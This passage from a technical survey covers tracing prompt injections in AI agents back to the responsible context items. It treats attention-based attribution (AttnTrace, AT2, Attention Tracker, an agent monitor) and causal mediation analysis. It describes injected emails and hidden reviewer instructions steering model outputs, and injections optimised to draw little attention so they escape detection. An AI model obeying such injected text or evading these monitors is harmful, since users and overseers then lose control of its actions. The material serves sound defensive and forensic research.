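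Sinks are only part of the problem with raw attention weights. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sinks from their main tests, ranked the remaining tokens by four measures, and set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero to see how much the model's predictions worsened. They also tried removing the lowest-ranked tokens. Raw attention weights identified the important tokens least well. Multiplying the weights by the size of the values helped, and also accounting for the values' direction helped most.

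Attention weights can also mislead because information can pass through intermediate tokens on its way to the output. In an early layer, the model may move an injected sentence's content to the full stop that follows it, and in a later layer it may copy from the full stop when it writes the address. The injected words then receive little direct attention from the output. The intermediate token can also belong to a different item. If the memory note comes after the email in the contract agent's context, the note's tokens can carry content from the email, and attention to the note then partly reflects the email's influence.

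The agent's written plan can also relay influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence back through the model's generated text. On two question sets, the method's scores predicted the effect of deleting sentences better than direct scores did in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

### AttnTrace

AttnTrace, by Wang and colleagues, traces a harmful output back to the responsible texts in a long context. It starts from the recorded output and a context split into texts, such as passages of 100 words. With its default settings, it works as follows:

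1. Draw 40% of the texts at random and leave out the rest.
2. Run the model on the user's instruction, the drawn texts and the recorded output, and collect the attention weights from the output tokens to the context tokens.
3. For each context token, average these weights over all output tokens, heads and layers.
4. Score each drawn text by the mean of its five highest token averages.
5. Repeat this for 30 random draws, add up each text's scores, and divide by 30.

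The investigator then examines the texts with the highest scores, five by default. If $a_i$ is the average weight of token $i$ and $R_t$ is the set of the $K=5$ highest-scoring tokens in text $t$, the score in draw $b$ and the final score over $B=30$ draws are

$$e_b(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in R_t} a_i, \qquad s(t) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b\,:\,t \text{ is in draw } b} e_b(t).$$

A text with fewer than five tokens uses all of them.

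Averaging only the five highest token weights keeps the rest of a long passage from diluting the score of a short injected instruction. Suppose a 120-token passage contains an injection, and five of its tokens have a weight of 0.01 while the other 115 have a weight of 0.0001. Its average over all tokens is about 0.0005, which is lower than that of a harmless passage whose tokens all have a weight of 0.0006. Averaging only the top five raises the injected passage's score to 0.01 and leaves the harmless passage's score at 0.0006.

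The highest-scoring tokens are often delimiters such as full stops, which behave like small attention sinks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses them to gather the content of the sentence. If so, their value vectors carry information to later tokens, while the value vector of the first token in the text is nearly empty, a difference that attention weights alone don't show.

The random draws deal with duplicated injections. When several texts call for the same output, attention spreads over all of them, and each gets a smaller weight. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the largest weight any one of $m$ such tokens can have in a given head:

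$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\!\left(-\|q\|\sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\right)},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much the tokens' keys differ. If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is zero and the limit is $1/m$, so ten identical tokens can have at most a tenth of the attention each. The bound limits what the weights can be without proving that they fall in practice, so the researchers also measured them. As they added poisoned documents to a context of fixed length, the largest weight on an important token did fall.

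In the contract case, about 60% of the draws that include the email leave out the note that duplicates it, so attention isn't split between the two copies. Even in the full context, each copy could receive a substantial share of attention, whereas leave-one-out scores both close to zero.

Investigators should allow for two features of AttnTrace. It supplies the recorded output in every draw, even if the drawn texts would never have led the model to write it. It also divides by the total number of draws rather than the number that included the text, so two equally influential texts that appeared in 9 and 15 draws would get scores in a ratio of 3 to 5. Using more draws or dividing by the number of appearances would reduce this chance variation.

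For a context of 30,000 tokens, the draws also reduce memory use to 39.9 gigabytes, from 74.8 when averaging over the full context. Tracing one output usually takes 10 to 20 seconds, and separate processors could handle the draws in parallel.

### Learning which heads to trust

AttnTrace weights all attention heads equally. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why this can be a poor choice. They gave a model an article about American football and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended mainly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the article.

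Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$. It scores context item $i$ as

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that the output pays to the item in that head, summed over the item's tokens and averaged over the output's. To learn the coefficients, the software carries out random removals like ContextCite's on many training examples. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the items left in correlate as closely as possible with the measured results, on a logit scale.

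Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new output takes less than half the time of a single run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 performed about as well as methods that carry out many removals for each new output, even on a model where plain averages of attention weights did badly. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained for the task.

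AT2 has one coefficient per head rather than per item, so two copies of an injection can both score highly. But AT2 adds the scores to predict the effect of deleting both copies. If each copy scores 2, it predicts that deleting one will have half the effect of deleting both, even though deleting one may have almost no effect.

The coefficients may also not generalise to attacks. In the AttnTrace experiments, AT2 did better than plain averaging at locating injected instructions but worse at locating documents planted to support a false answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that which attention heads matter depends on the task.

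### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses selected attention heads to detect whether an input contains an injection. The paper reports that when an attack succeeds, some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one, and it calls this shift the distraction effect.

To find these heads, they asked GPT-4 for 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction. For each head, they measured how much attention the last token of the input paid to the original instruction. They kept a head only if its average on normal inputs minus four standard deviations was above its average on attacked inputs plus four standard deviations.

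For a new input, the focus score is the attention on the original instruction, averaged over the chosen heads. A score below a set threshold raises an alarm. Calculating the score doesn't require running the model again, since the model has already computed the weights. The score is one number for the whole input, so an investigator would need another method to find the responsible item.

Hung and colleagues reported that the chosen heads worked across datasets, but the method did worse on agent tasks. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) measured how often it ranked a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Across five open models, the average was 97% on a set of short prompts and 57% on banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Guessing would give 50%. Choosing the heads from AgentDojo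 examples raised the AgentDojo average only to 62%.

Part of the reason is that many heads shifted attention in the opposite direction. In one small model, 42% of heads paid relatively more attention to the user's task when the tool result contained an attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of them. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, gives every head a positive or negative weight. It reached 94% after training on AgentDojo, but only 62% to 65% after training on other data. The AgentDojo sample had 51 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to assume that heads chosen on short prompts will work for agents.

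### Text selection in AgentWatcher

Detectors often do worse on long inputs, so finding the influential passages first can help. In an experiment with AttnTrace, a detector called DataSentinel flagged every long context as malicious, including the clean ones. When it received only the three texts that AttnTrace scored highest, it flagged 6% of clean contexts, but it also missed some attacks.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) builds this selection into a monitor for agents. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor runs an attribution model once on the user's task, the retrieved content and the action. It averages the attention from the action to each context token over all heads and layers. It then slides a short window across the context to find the stretch with the highest average attention, and keeps that stretch with some text on either side. It repeats this to get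 several separate passages. Because the windows can start anywhere, they are less likely than fixed passages to cut an injected instruction in two.

A second language model, the monitor, receives these passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Under one rule, instructions in the content are harmless if the agent needs them to complete the user's task. The monitor answers yes or no, gives its reasoning, and copies out any injection it finds. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73% to 71%.

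AgentWatcher uses attribution only to decide what text the monitor reads. The paper calls the selected text "causally influential", but the selection step never removes that text to see whether the action changes. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor flags an instruction to send money even though the agent's action was a harmless request for the date. This is reasonable for a live defence, because the agent might follow the instruction later. An investigator can conclude from the alarm that the passage contains an injection, but not that the injection caused the action. The monitor would also miss any injection outside the selected passages.

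### Does attention show causal influence?

The case for treating average attention as a measure of influence depends on five premises:

1. In a transformer, a context item can affect later tokens only through attention.
2. A head's weight on a token shows how much that token contributes to the head's output.
3. Averaging over heads and layers keeps the items in the right order.
4. Attention from the output tokens to the context also captures influence that travels through other tokens.
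5. Whatever the item contributes makes the recorded output more likely.

If all five hold, the item with the most attention had the most influence. The claim that information moves between tokens only through attention is true of the standard architecture, so an item that gets no attention from any later token has no effect. But the formula never gives a weight of exactly zero, so this rarely rules anything out. Sinks weaken the link between weight and contribution, differences between heads make plain averaging less reliable, and relays make direct attention a less reliable measure of influence.

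The premise that attended items make the output more likely fails for Alice's real address, which probably made the harmful call less likely. Leave-one-out can show this effect with a negative score, but average attention can't. It might rank the directory result highly because the model attended to the address before rejecting it.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found the same year that a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but gradients, which measure the response to very small changes, predicted it better.

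Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these findings do not fully refute an explanatory role for attention, according to the summary in Dangal and Shakya's *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). This is reasonable because even if different weights could have produced the same output, the weights the model actually used may still have helped produce it. Most of this early work tested models that classify texts rather than write them.

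Dangal and Shakya increased attention to punctuation and function words such as "of" and "the" by 16% to 24% in small text-generating models, and found little or no overall benefit to the models' predictions. This is limited evidence against reading importance directly from weights, because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while some of the missing effects were at distances of 40 to 90. Function words also differ from an injected instruction.

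Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave models two passages with different false answers, for example one placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara and the other in Calgary, so the model's answer showed which passage it had used. Average attention was poor at identifying that passage. The best of the four methods, MechLight, used attention from a head that earlier work on the models' internals had linked to the use of context. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which covers the same experiments, reports that MechLight still ranked the passage the model had used higher when the researchers swapped the order of the passages.

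Injections also seem hard to hide from attention-based attribution. Wang and colleagues optimised malicious texts both to produce a chosen answer and to receive little attention in one layer. They could not easily push the average attention weight below about 0.003 while keeping the attack working, whereas harmless texts typically stayed below 0.001. A better optimiser might be able to lower the weight further without breaking the attack.

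The tests support using attention to identify items that may have caused the output. Showing that a given item did cause it requires an intervention. AT2 gets its causal information from the removals used in training, and an investigator can get the same kind of information for a particular incident by removing the highest-scoring items and running the model again.

### Access, calibration and surrogates

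All these methods need the model's weights and the exact sequence of tokens it processed, including its own earlier text. Commercial interfaces generally don't provide attention weights. Even with an open model, fast inference software may not store the attention weights, though AT2's implementation can recompute the ones it needs from the model's internal vectors.

The scores also need a baseline that holds for attacked inputs. Sun and colleagues found that all four methods became less accurate as contexts grew longer, and that both attention-based methods favoured the earlier of two passages. If the email comes before the note, its higher score may partly reflect its position. An investigator can swap the two and score the context again, or score a harmless email in the same place. Head coefficients and alarm thresholds need testing on traces from the same kind of agent, with and without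 attacks.

Nobody outside the company can see a closed model's attention weights, so the investigator has to use an open model as a surrogate. The surrogate processes the same context and the closed model's recorded output, and the investigator uses its attention weights instead. In one AttnTrace case, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of a paper containing a hidden instruction to praise it. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, processed the 18,350-word paper and the review, and the passage with the instruction got the highest score.

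As with the proxy in CausalArmor, a surrogate model works only if the same texts influence both it and the closed model. An obvious command to ignore previous instructions probably affects many models alike, but an attack tuned to one model's quirks may not. The investigator can check the passages selected using the surrogate by removing them and querying the closed model again. When Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-5, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero on one set of questions. A drop like this shows that the removed passages mattered as a group, but not how much each one contributed.

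## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects in epidemiology

Removing the email from the contract agent's context shows how much the email mattered, but not whether it worked by changing the plan. Epidemiologists study this kind of question with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an exposure's effect on health runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and how much bypasses it. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill may increase the risk directly and reduce it by preventing pregnancy. The pill's overall effect depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, but its direct effect on the blood is biologically more stable, so researchers can apply it to other populations.

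### Why adjusting for the mediator can fail

James Robins, who trained as a physician, came to causal questions through workers' compensation cases. He regularly had to testify on whether chemicals at work had "more probably than not" caused a worker's illness or death, as Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*. Most epidemiological papers of the time discussed direct and indirect effects informally. In 1986, Robins became the first to define them mathematically for exposures that change over time.

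Researchers usually estimated a direct effect by comparing exposed and unexposed people who had the same value of the mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that this can give a wrong answer. Suppose a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin. Among the patients who take aspirin, many of the treated ones do so because the drug gave them headaches. The untreated ones must take it for some other reason, perhaps a second illness that also slows their recovery. In that case, comparing the two groups makes the drug look better than it is.

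Robins and Greenland also considered a crossover trial, in which each patient spends one period on the drug and another off it, in random order. Even this design cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Separating them requires knowing how patients would do on the drug with the aspirin habits they have off it, but the trial only shows how they do in each period with the aspirin they take in that period.

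If the exposure and the mediator are assumed not to interact, the drug helps a given patient by the same amount at every dose of aspirin. A trial that fixes the dose then measures the direct effect, and subtracting this from the total effect gives the indirect effect. Without that assumption, researchers need definitions that still make sense when the drug's benefit depends on the aspirin dose.

### The effects and their formulas

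Pearl's main example is a drug of this kind. Let $A=1$ if a patient takes the drug and $A=0$ if not, let $M$ be the patient's aspirin use (here $M$ is the mediator, not the memory note), and let $Y=1$ if the patient recovers. The definitions use three hypothetical quantities:

- $M(a)$ is the aspirin the patient would take if the treatment were $a$.
- $Y(a,m)$ is the patient's outcome if someone set the treatment to $a$ and the aspirin to $m$.
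- $Y(a,M(a'))$ is the outcome if the patient had treatment $a$ but took the aspirin that would have followed treatment $a'$.

When $a$ and $a'$ are the same, the last of these is just the ordinary outcome, so $Y(a)=Y(a,M(a))$. With $E$ for the average over patients, the main effects are:

| Effect | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$ | The drug's benefit under patients' existing aspirin habits |
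| Controlled direct, at level $m$ | $E[Y(1,m)-Y(0,m)]$ | The drug's benefit if every patient took the same dose $m$ of aspirin |
| Natural direct | $E[Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0))]$ | The drug's benefit if it did not change anyone's aspirin use |
| Natural indirect | $E[Y(0,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))]$ | The benefit to untreated patients of taking the aspirin they would have taken on the drug |

The two direct effects suit different decisions. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect at each aspirin dose. A manufacturer planning to remove the headache side effect needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. The natural direct effect also matches a legal test for discrimination. In a 1996 ruling that Pearl quotes, a US court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way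 if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

There is no controlled indirect effect. Researchers can block the indirect route by holding the mediator fixed, but the direct route has no variable they can hold fixed. The natural indirect effect avoids this problem by keeping the exposure the same and changing only the mediator. It too can describe a real policy. If employers could no longer find out an applicant's sex, sex could affect hiring only through qualifications.

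### One effect, two decompositions

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Let $A$ be the drug, $M$ the aspirin and $Y$ recovery, so that $M=A$ and $Y=A\times M$. Then $Y(1,1)=1$ and the other three values of $Y(a,m)$ are zero. The total effect is $Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=1$.

To divide this effect between the two routes, one can change the drug and the aspirin one at a time. The answer depends on which changes first:

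| Changed first | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | $Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)=0$ | $Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)=1$ | 1 |
| Aspirin | $Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)=1$ | $Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)=0$ | 1 |

Both decompositions are valid. The whole effect is indirect in one, because the drug did nothing without the aspirin, and direct in the other, because the aspirin did nothing without the drug.

Robins and Greenland called an effect "pure" if the other route is switched off when it is measured and "total" if the other route is already on. The pure direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to the overall effect, as do the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect. For Pearl's patient, the overall effect is 1, but the two pure effects add up to 0 and the two total effects add up to 2. Pearl later introduced the term "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, while Steen and Vansteelandt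 (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use it for the total one. The patient's natural indirect effect is therefore 0 by Pearl's definition and 1 by Steen and Vansteelandt's.

The quantity behind the disagreement is the mediated interaction. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, give the formula for an exposure and a mediator that each take the values 0 and 1:

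$$\bigl[Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)\bigr]\times\bigl[M(1)-M(0)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the interaction between drug and aspirin, which has the same form as the interaction between the email and the note in the contract case. The second is the drug's effect on aspirin use. Both equal 1 for this patient, so the mediated interaction is 1 and accounts for all of the total effect. If either bracket were zero, the two decompositions would agree. Otherwise, one counts the mediated interaction as indirect and the other counts it as direct. The proportion mediated (the indirect effect divided by the total effect) would therefore be 100% or 0% here, depending on the decomposition. It is also misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

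Reporting the mediated interaction separately avoids the arbitrary choice. The patient's total effect is then the sum of a pure direct effect of 0, a pure indirect effect of 0 and a mediated interaction of 1. A four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which Gao and colleagues review, also splits the pure direct effect into a controlled direct effect and a "reference interaction". This split requires a reference level for the mediator. Both parts are 0 if the reference is no aspirin, and they are 1 and −1 respectively if it is aspirin. The mediated interaction is 1 in either case.

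### Two mediators in sequence

With more than one mediator, the number of possible answers grows quickly. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, studied how heavy drinking raises blood pressure. Drinking may change a man's body mass index (BMI), $M_1$, and the level in his blood of an enzyme called GGT, $M_2$. BMI also affects GGT. The general hypothetical outcome has four places for the exposure:

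$$Y\bigl(a_1,\;M_1(a_2),\;M_2(a_3,\,M_1(a_4))\bigr).$$

Each place acts as a switch for one route:

| Switch | Route |
|---|---|
| $a_1$ | Drinking → blood pressure |
| $a_2$ | Drinking → BMI → blood pressure |
| $a_3$ | Drinking → GGT → blood pressure |
| $a_4$ | Drinking → BMI → GGT → blood pressure |

The path-specific effect along a route is the change in the average outcome when that route's switch goes from 0 to 1 and the other three stay fixed. Those three switches have $2^3=8$ possible settings, so each of the four routes has eight versions of its effect, for 32 in all.

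Picking one version for each route gives $8^4=4{,}096$ possible sums. Daniel and colleagues prove that exactly 24 of them always equal the total effect. These correspond to the $4!=24$ orders in which someone could turn on the four switches. Turning them on in the order of the table, for example, gives

$$\text{total}=D_{000}+I^{(1)}_{100}+I^{(2)}_{110}+I^{(12)}_{111},$$

where $D$ is the direct effect, the $I$s are the effects through BMI alone, GGT alone and both, and the subscripts show the settings of the other three switches. With $n$ mediators in sequence there are $2^n$ routes and $(2^n)!$ decompositions, which comes to 40,320 for three mediators.

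The one-mediator case extends to this setting. Let $M_1=A$, $M_2=A\times M_1$ and $Y=A\times M_1\times M_2$. The outcome is then $a_1a_2a_3a_4$, which is 1 only when all four switches are on. Each decomposition assigns the whole effect to the route it switches on last, so each route gets the whole effect in six of the 24 decompositions and none of it in the other eighteen.

One remedy is to average over all 24 decompositions. Daniel and colleagues' summary effect for a route is a weighted average of its eight versions. The versions with the other switches all off and all on get a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six get 1/12 each. These are the Shapley value's weights, with four routes in place of four context items. In the extended example, each route's summary effect is 1/4. The summary effects add up to the total effect, but with two or more mediators Daniel and colleagues know of no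 experiment that would give them an intuitive meaning. They recommend also reporting how much the eight versions vary. Another remedy is to merge routes. Combining the two that pass through BMI leaves three effects and six decompositions.

All 24 decompositions gave similar results in their data, which covered 1,275 men in Izhevsk, Russia, because the interactions were weak. Heavy drinking, defined as more than 10 litres of pure alcohol in a year, raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.6 mmHg (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). About 3 mmHg of this ran through GGT alone, and a little over 5 was direct. There was little evidence of any effect through BMI. The crude measure of drinking may matter more than the choice of decomposition. The study had collected detailed information on the men's drinking, but this analysis reduced it to heavy or not. GGT is a good indicator of how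 much a man drinks, so some of the effect attributed to GGT may be due to the drinking itself.

### Confounding and cross-world assumptions

An effect is identifiable if researchers could calculate it from the distribution of what they observe. The table lists assumptions that are together sufficient for identifiability. $C$ stands for characteristics that researchers measured before the exposure.

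| Assumption | Statement | Effects that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | People who actually had $A=a$ and $M=m$ show the outcome $Y(a,m)$, and likewise for the mediator | All |
| Positivity | The relevant values of exposure and mediator occur among people with each value of $C$ | All |
| No unmeasured confounding of exposure and outcome | $Y(a,m)$ is independent of $A$, given $C$ | All |
| No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome | $Y(a,m)$ is independent of $M$, given $A=a$ and $C$ | Controlled and natural |
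| No unmeasured confounding of exposure and mediator | $M(a)$ is independent of $A$, given $C$ | Natural |
| Cross-world independence | $Y(a,m)$ is independent of $M(a')$, given $C$, even when $a$ and $a'$ differ | Natural |

Randomising the exposure removes confounding of the exposure's effects, but not confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The researchers wanted to know how far the workshops reduced depression by helping people find work. Only the invitations were randomised. People who were less depressed at the start may have found work more easily and also felt better later, so the analysis has to adjust for their initial depression. In principle, a further experiment could remove this confounding by randomising the mediator too.

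No experiment of that kind can guarantee cross-world independence. This assumption says that among patients with the same measured characteristics, those who would take aspirin without the drug respond to the drug, at a given aspirin dose, in the same way as those who would not. It relates $Y(1,m)$, a patient's outcome on the drug, to $M(0)$, the same patient's aspirin use off it. Each patient in a trial is either on the drug or off it, so the trial provides no data on how the two are related.

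Pearl's causal model implies the assumption when there is no confounding. The model treats each variable as a fixed function of its causes and a random error:

$$M=f_M(A,\varepsilon_M),\qquad Y=f_Y(A,M,\varepsilon_Y).$$

If the errors are independent, then $M(0)$, which varies only with $\varepsilon_M$, is independent of $Y(1,m)$, which varies only with $\varepsilon_Y$. Robins's model is weaker because it permits dependence between errors from incompatible hypothetical worlds. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that no randomised trial could detect such dependence. Two researchers can therefore agree on the causal diagram and the result of every possible trial, but still disagree about whether the data determine the natural direct effect.

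If all the assumptions hold, the following expression, which researchers call the mediation formula, gives the average of any $Y(a,M(a'))$:

$$E[Y(a,M(a'))]=\sum_{c}\sum_{m}E[Y\mid a,m,c]\;P(m\mid a',c)\;P(c).$$

It takes the outcomes from people with exposure $a$ and weights them by how common each mediator value is among people with exposure $a'$. In an invented trial with no confounding, suppose that 20% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients take aspirin, with these recovery rates:

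| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 20% | 30% |
| Treated | 40% | 80% |

Treated patients recover 72% of the time and untreated patients 22%, so the total effect is 50 percentage points. If treated patients took aspirin as often as untreated patients do, their recovery rate would be $0.8\times40+0.2\times80=48\%$. If untreated patients took aspirin as often as treated patients do, theirs would be $0.2\times20+0.8\times30=28\%$. Using the first rate, the total effect splits into 26 points direct (48 − 22) and 24 indirect (72 − 48). Using the second, it splits into 44 direct (72 − 28) and 6 indirect (28 − 22). The 18-point difference between the two direct effects is the mediated interaction. A claim that the drug works "mostly directly" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which split it refers to.

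### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects are out of reach even if cross-world independence holds for every variable and its causes. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the pattern in the causal graph that is responsible. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The relevant part of the graph looks like this:

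```
                     value with AZT
AZT ----> pneumonia ---------------------------> survival
              |                                      ^
              |  value without AZT                   |
              +-------------------> antibiotics -----+
```

On the upper route, pneumonia must take the value it would have with AZT, while at the same time, on the lower route, it must take the value it would have without AZT. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes his story. In general, a variable is a recanting witness if the exposure's effect passes through it to the outcome along one route, while another route from it to the outcome must be held as if the exposure had not changed.

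A small example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows what goes wrong. Suppose that doctors give antibiotics to every patient with pneumonia, that pneumonia kills only patients who go without antibiotics, and that AZT affects survival in no other way. Each population contains three equally common types of patient:

| Type | Population 1: pneumonia without AZT / with AZT | Population 2: pneumonia without AZT / with AZT |
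|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes / no | Yes / yes |
| Second third | No / yes | No / yes |
| Last third | No / yes | No / no |

In both populations, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. A trial that assigns AZT, antibiotics or even pneumonia will produce the same results in both. But the effect in question depends on how many patients would get pneumonia with AZT but not without it, because those patients would lack antibiotics. They make up two thirds of population 1 and one third of population 2, so AZT would kill twice as many people in population 1.

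Avin and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind cannot determine an effect if the graph contains a recanting witness for it, unless there are further restrictions, such as linear relationships between the variables. Under Pearl's model, experiments can determine the effect if there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause. For example, AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so researchers can answer the same question about painkillers by blocking AZT's effect on headaches. This approach doesn't work for pneumonia, because pneumonia also affects survival directly.

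Recanting witnesses are common in practice. In the job-search trial, the workshops may have raised people's confidence, which could both help them find work and improve their mood. Calculating the indirect effect through employment means setting confidence to its workshop level when predicting whether someone finds a job, but to its booklet level when predicting their mood. Measuring confidence does not help, because the calculation depends on how each person's confidence after the workshops relates to what that same person's confidence would have been with the booklet.

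BMI causes the same problem in the drinking study. Only eight of the 32 effects are identifiable, and none of the eight is an effect through BMI alone or through BMI and GGT together. Each of the 24 decompositions includes one effect of each kind, so none is fully identifiable. Daniel and colleagues assumed a range of correlations, from zero to perfect, between a man's BMI if he drank heavily and his BMI if he did not, and the estimates hardly changed. Merging the two routes through BMI would remove the problem, because BMI would then take only one value at a time.

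### Can any experiment check a natural effect?

Critics of natural effects object to relying on an assumption that no study could disprove. To observe $Y(1,M(0))$, a researcher would have to learn how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, return the patient to exactly the same condition, and then give the drug with that amount of aspirin. Pearl accepts that testing the same people twice is rarely feasible. By the second treatment period, the disease and the patient may have changed.

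Pearl replies that the natural direct effect predicts whether the drug will still work once the manufacturer removes the headache side effect. That prediction is useful, but it rests on cross-world independence until the manufacturer tests the new drug.

In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), Robins, Richardson and Shpitser instead start from the future trial and imagine splitting the exposure into components that act through different routes. If one ingredient of the drug fights the disease and another causes the headaches, a trial could give patients the first without the second. The direct effect is then the ordinary effect of one ingredient. Defining it doesn't require combining two hypothetical worlds, and a later trial can confirm or refute the estimate. The paper proves that this approach is closely related to the older definitions under Pearl's model, except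 where there is a recanting witness.

How convincing this is depends on whether the components exist. A chemist may be able to reformulate a drug, and an employer can hide an applicant's sex from the people making the decision, but it is much harder to imagine alcohol that raises blood pressure in every usual way except through GGT.

### Interventional effects

Another response is to replace the natural effects with quantities that an experiment could measure. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, explain the most common ones, interventional direct and indirect effects. Instead of giving patients the aspirin they would themselves have taken under treatment $a'$, the researcher draws an amount at random from what patients with the same measured characteristics would take under $a'$. With $G_{a'}$ for this random draw, one version of each effect is

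$$\text{direct}=E[Y(1,G_0)]-E[Y(0,G_0)],\qquad \text{indirect}=E[Y(1,G_1)]-E[Y(1,G_0)].$$

One trial could record how much aspirin people take with and without the drug, and a second could assign the drug and hand out aspirin at random in those proportions. Interventional effects don't require cross-world independence. They can still be identified when the exposure changes a confounder of the mediator and the outcome (confidence, in the job-search trial), if the researchers measured that confounder. If cross-world independence holds, the interventional and natural effects are equal.

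The drawback is that interventional effects describe what reassigning the mediator would do, which can differ from what the exposure did to anybody. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these effects are not defined so as to add up to the total effect. The gap can be large. Suppose the drug makes half of all patients take aspirin, but aspirin does nothing for them. Aspirin would cure the other half, but they never take it, with or without the drug. The drug has no direct effect on anyone, so its total effect and natural indirect effect are both zero for every patient.

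The lottery gives a different result. With the drug, half of all patients take aspirin, so half of each group would receive it, including half of the patients whom aspirin cures. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points, even though the drug never helped any patient through aspirin. If the researchers had measured which group each patient belonged to and drawn the aspirin separately within each group, the effect would be zero. An interventional effect is useful for deciding whether to change the mediator across a population, but it is a poor explanation of what happened in a particular case.

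## Path-specific effects within a single model response

Removal and attention methods rank context items as causes of one output. A path-specific effect is the part of a single cause's effect that is transmitted along a chosen path.

### Ranking items and dividing an effect

Suppose the contract agent writes its plan and its tool call in one response. The email and the memory note have nearly equal Shapley values, so the investigator knows to delete both. These values do not show whether a safeguard that inspects plans would have stopped the call. To find out, the investigator has to trace the effect of one item, here the email, and remove the note first. While the note is in the context, the email's total effect is only 2 percentage points, which is almost too small to divide between paths.

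Without the note, the injected sentence in the email raises the rate of the harmful call from 1% to 87%. The investigator can pair each version of the email with each version of the plan by putting the plan's text into the response and letting the model continue. The table shows invented rates of the harmful call.

| | Plan written without the injection | Plan written with the injection |
|---|---|---|
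| Email without the injection | 1% | 70% |
| Email with the injection | 40% | 87% |

A safeguard that replaced every affected plan with a clean one would reduce the rate from 87% to 40%, so the application would also need a check on the call. The pure indirect effect, through the plan alone, is 69 points, and the pure direct effect is 39 points. Their sum exceeds the total effect of 86 points because either route alone is often sufficient, so the mediated interaction is −22 points. These figures don't measure the effect of the note, which may have acted by other routes.

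### Activation patching

The mediator can also be a variable inside the model. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and the model's prediction. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1.

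A neuron's indirect effect is the change in the model's output when "nurse" stays in the prompt but the neuron is set to the value it takes with "man". Its direct effect is the change when "man" replaces "nurse" in the prompt but the neuron is held at its "nurse" value. In this experiment, relatively few components carried much of the total effect.

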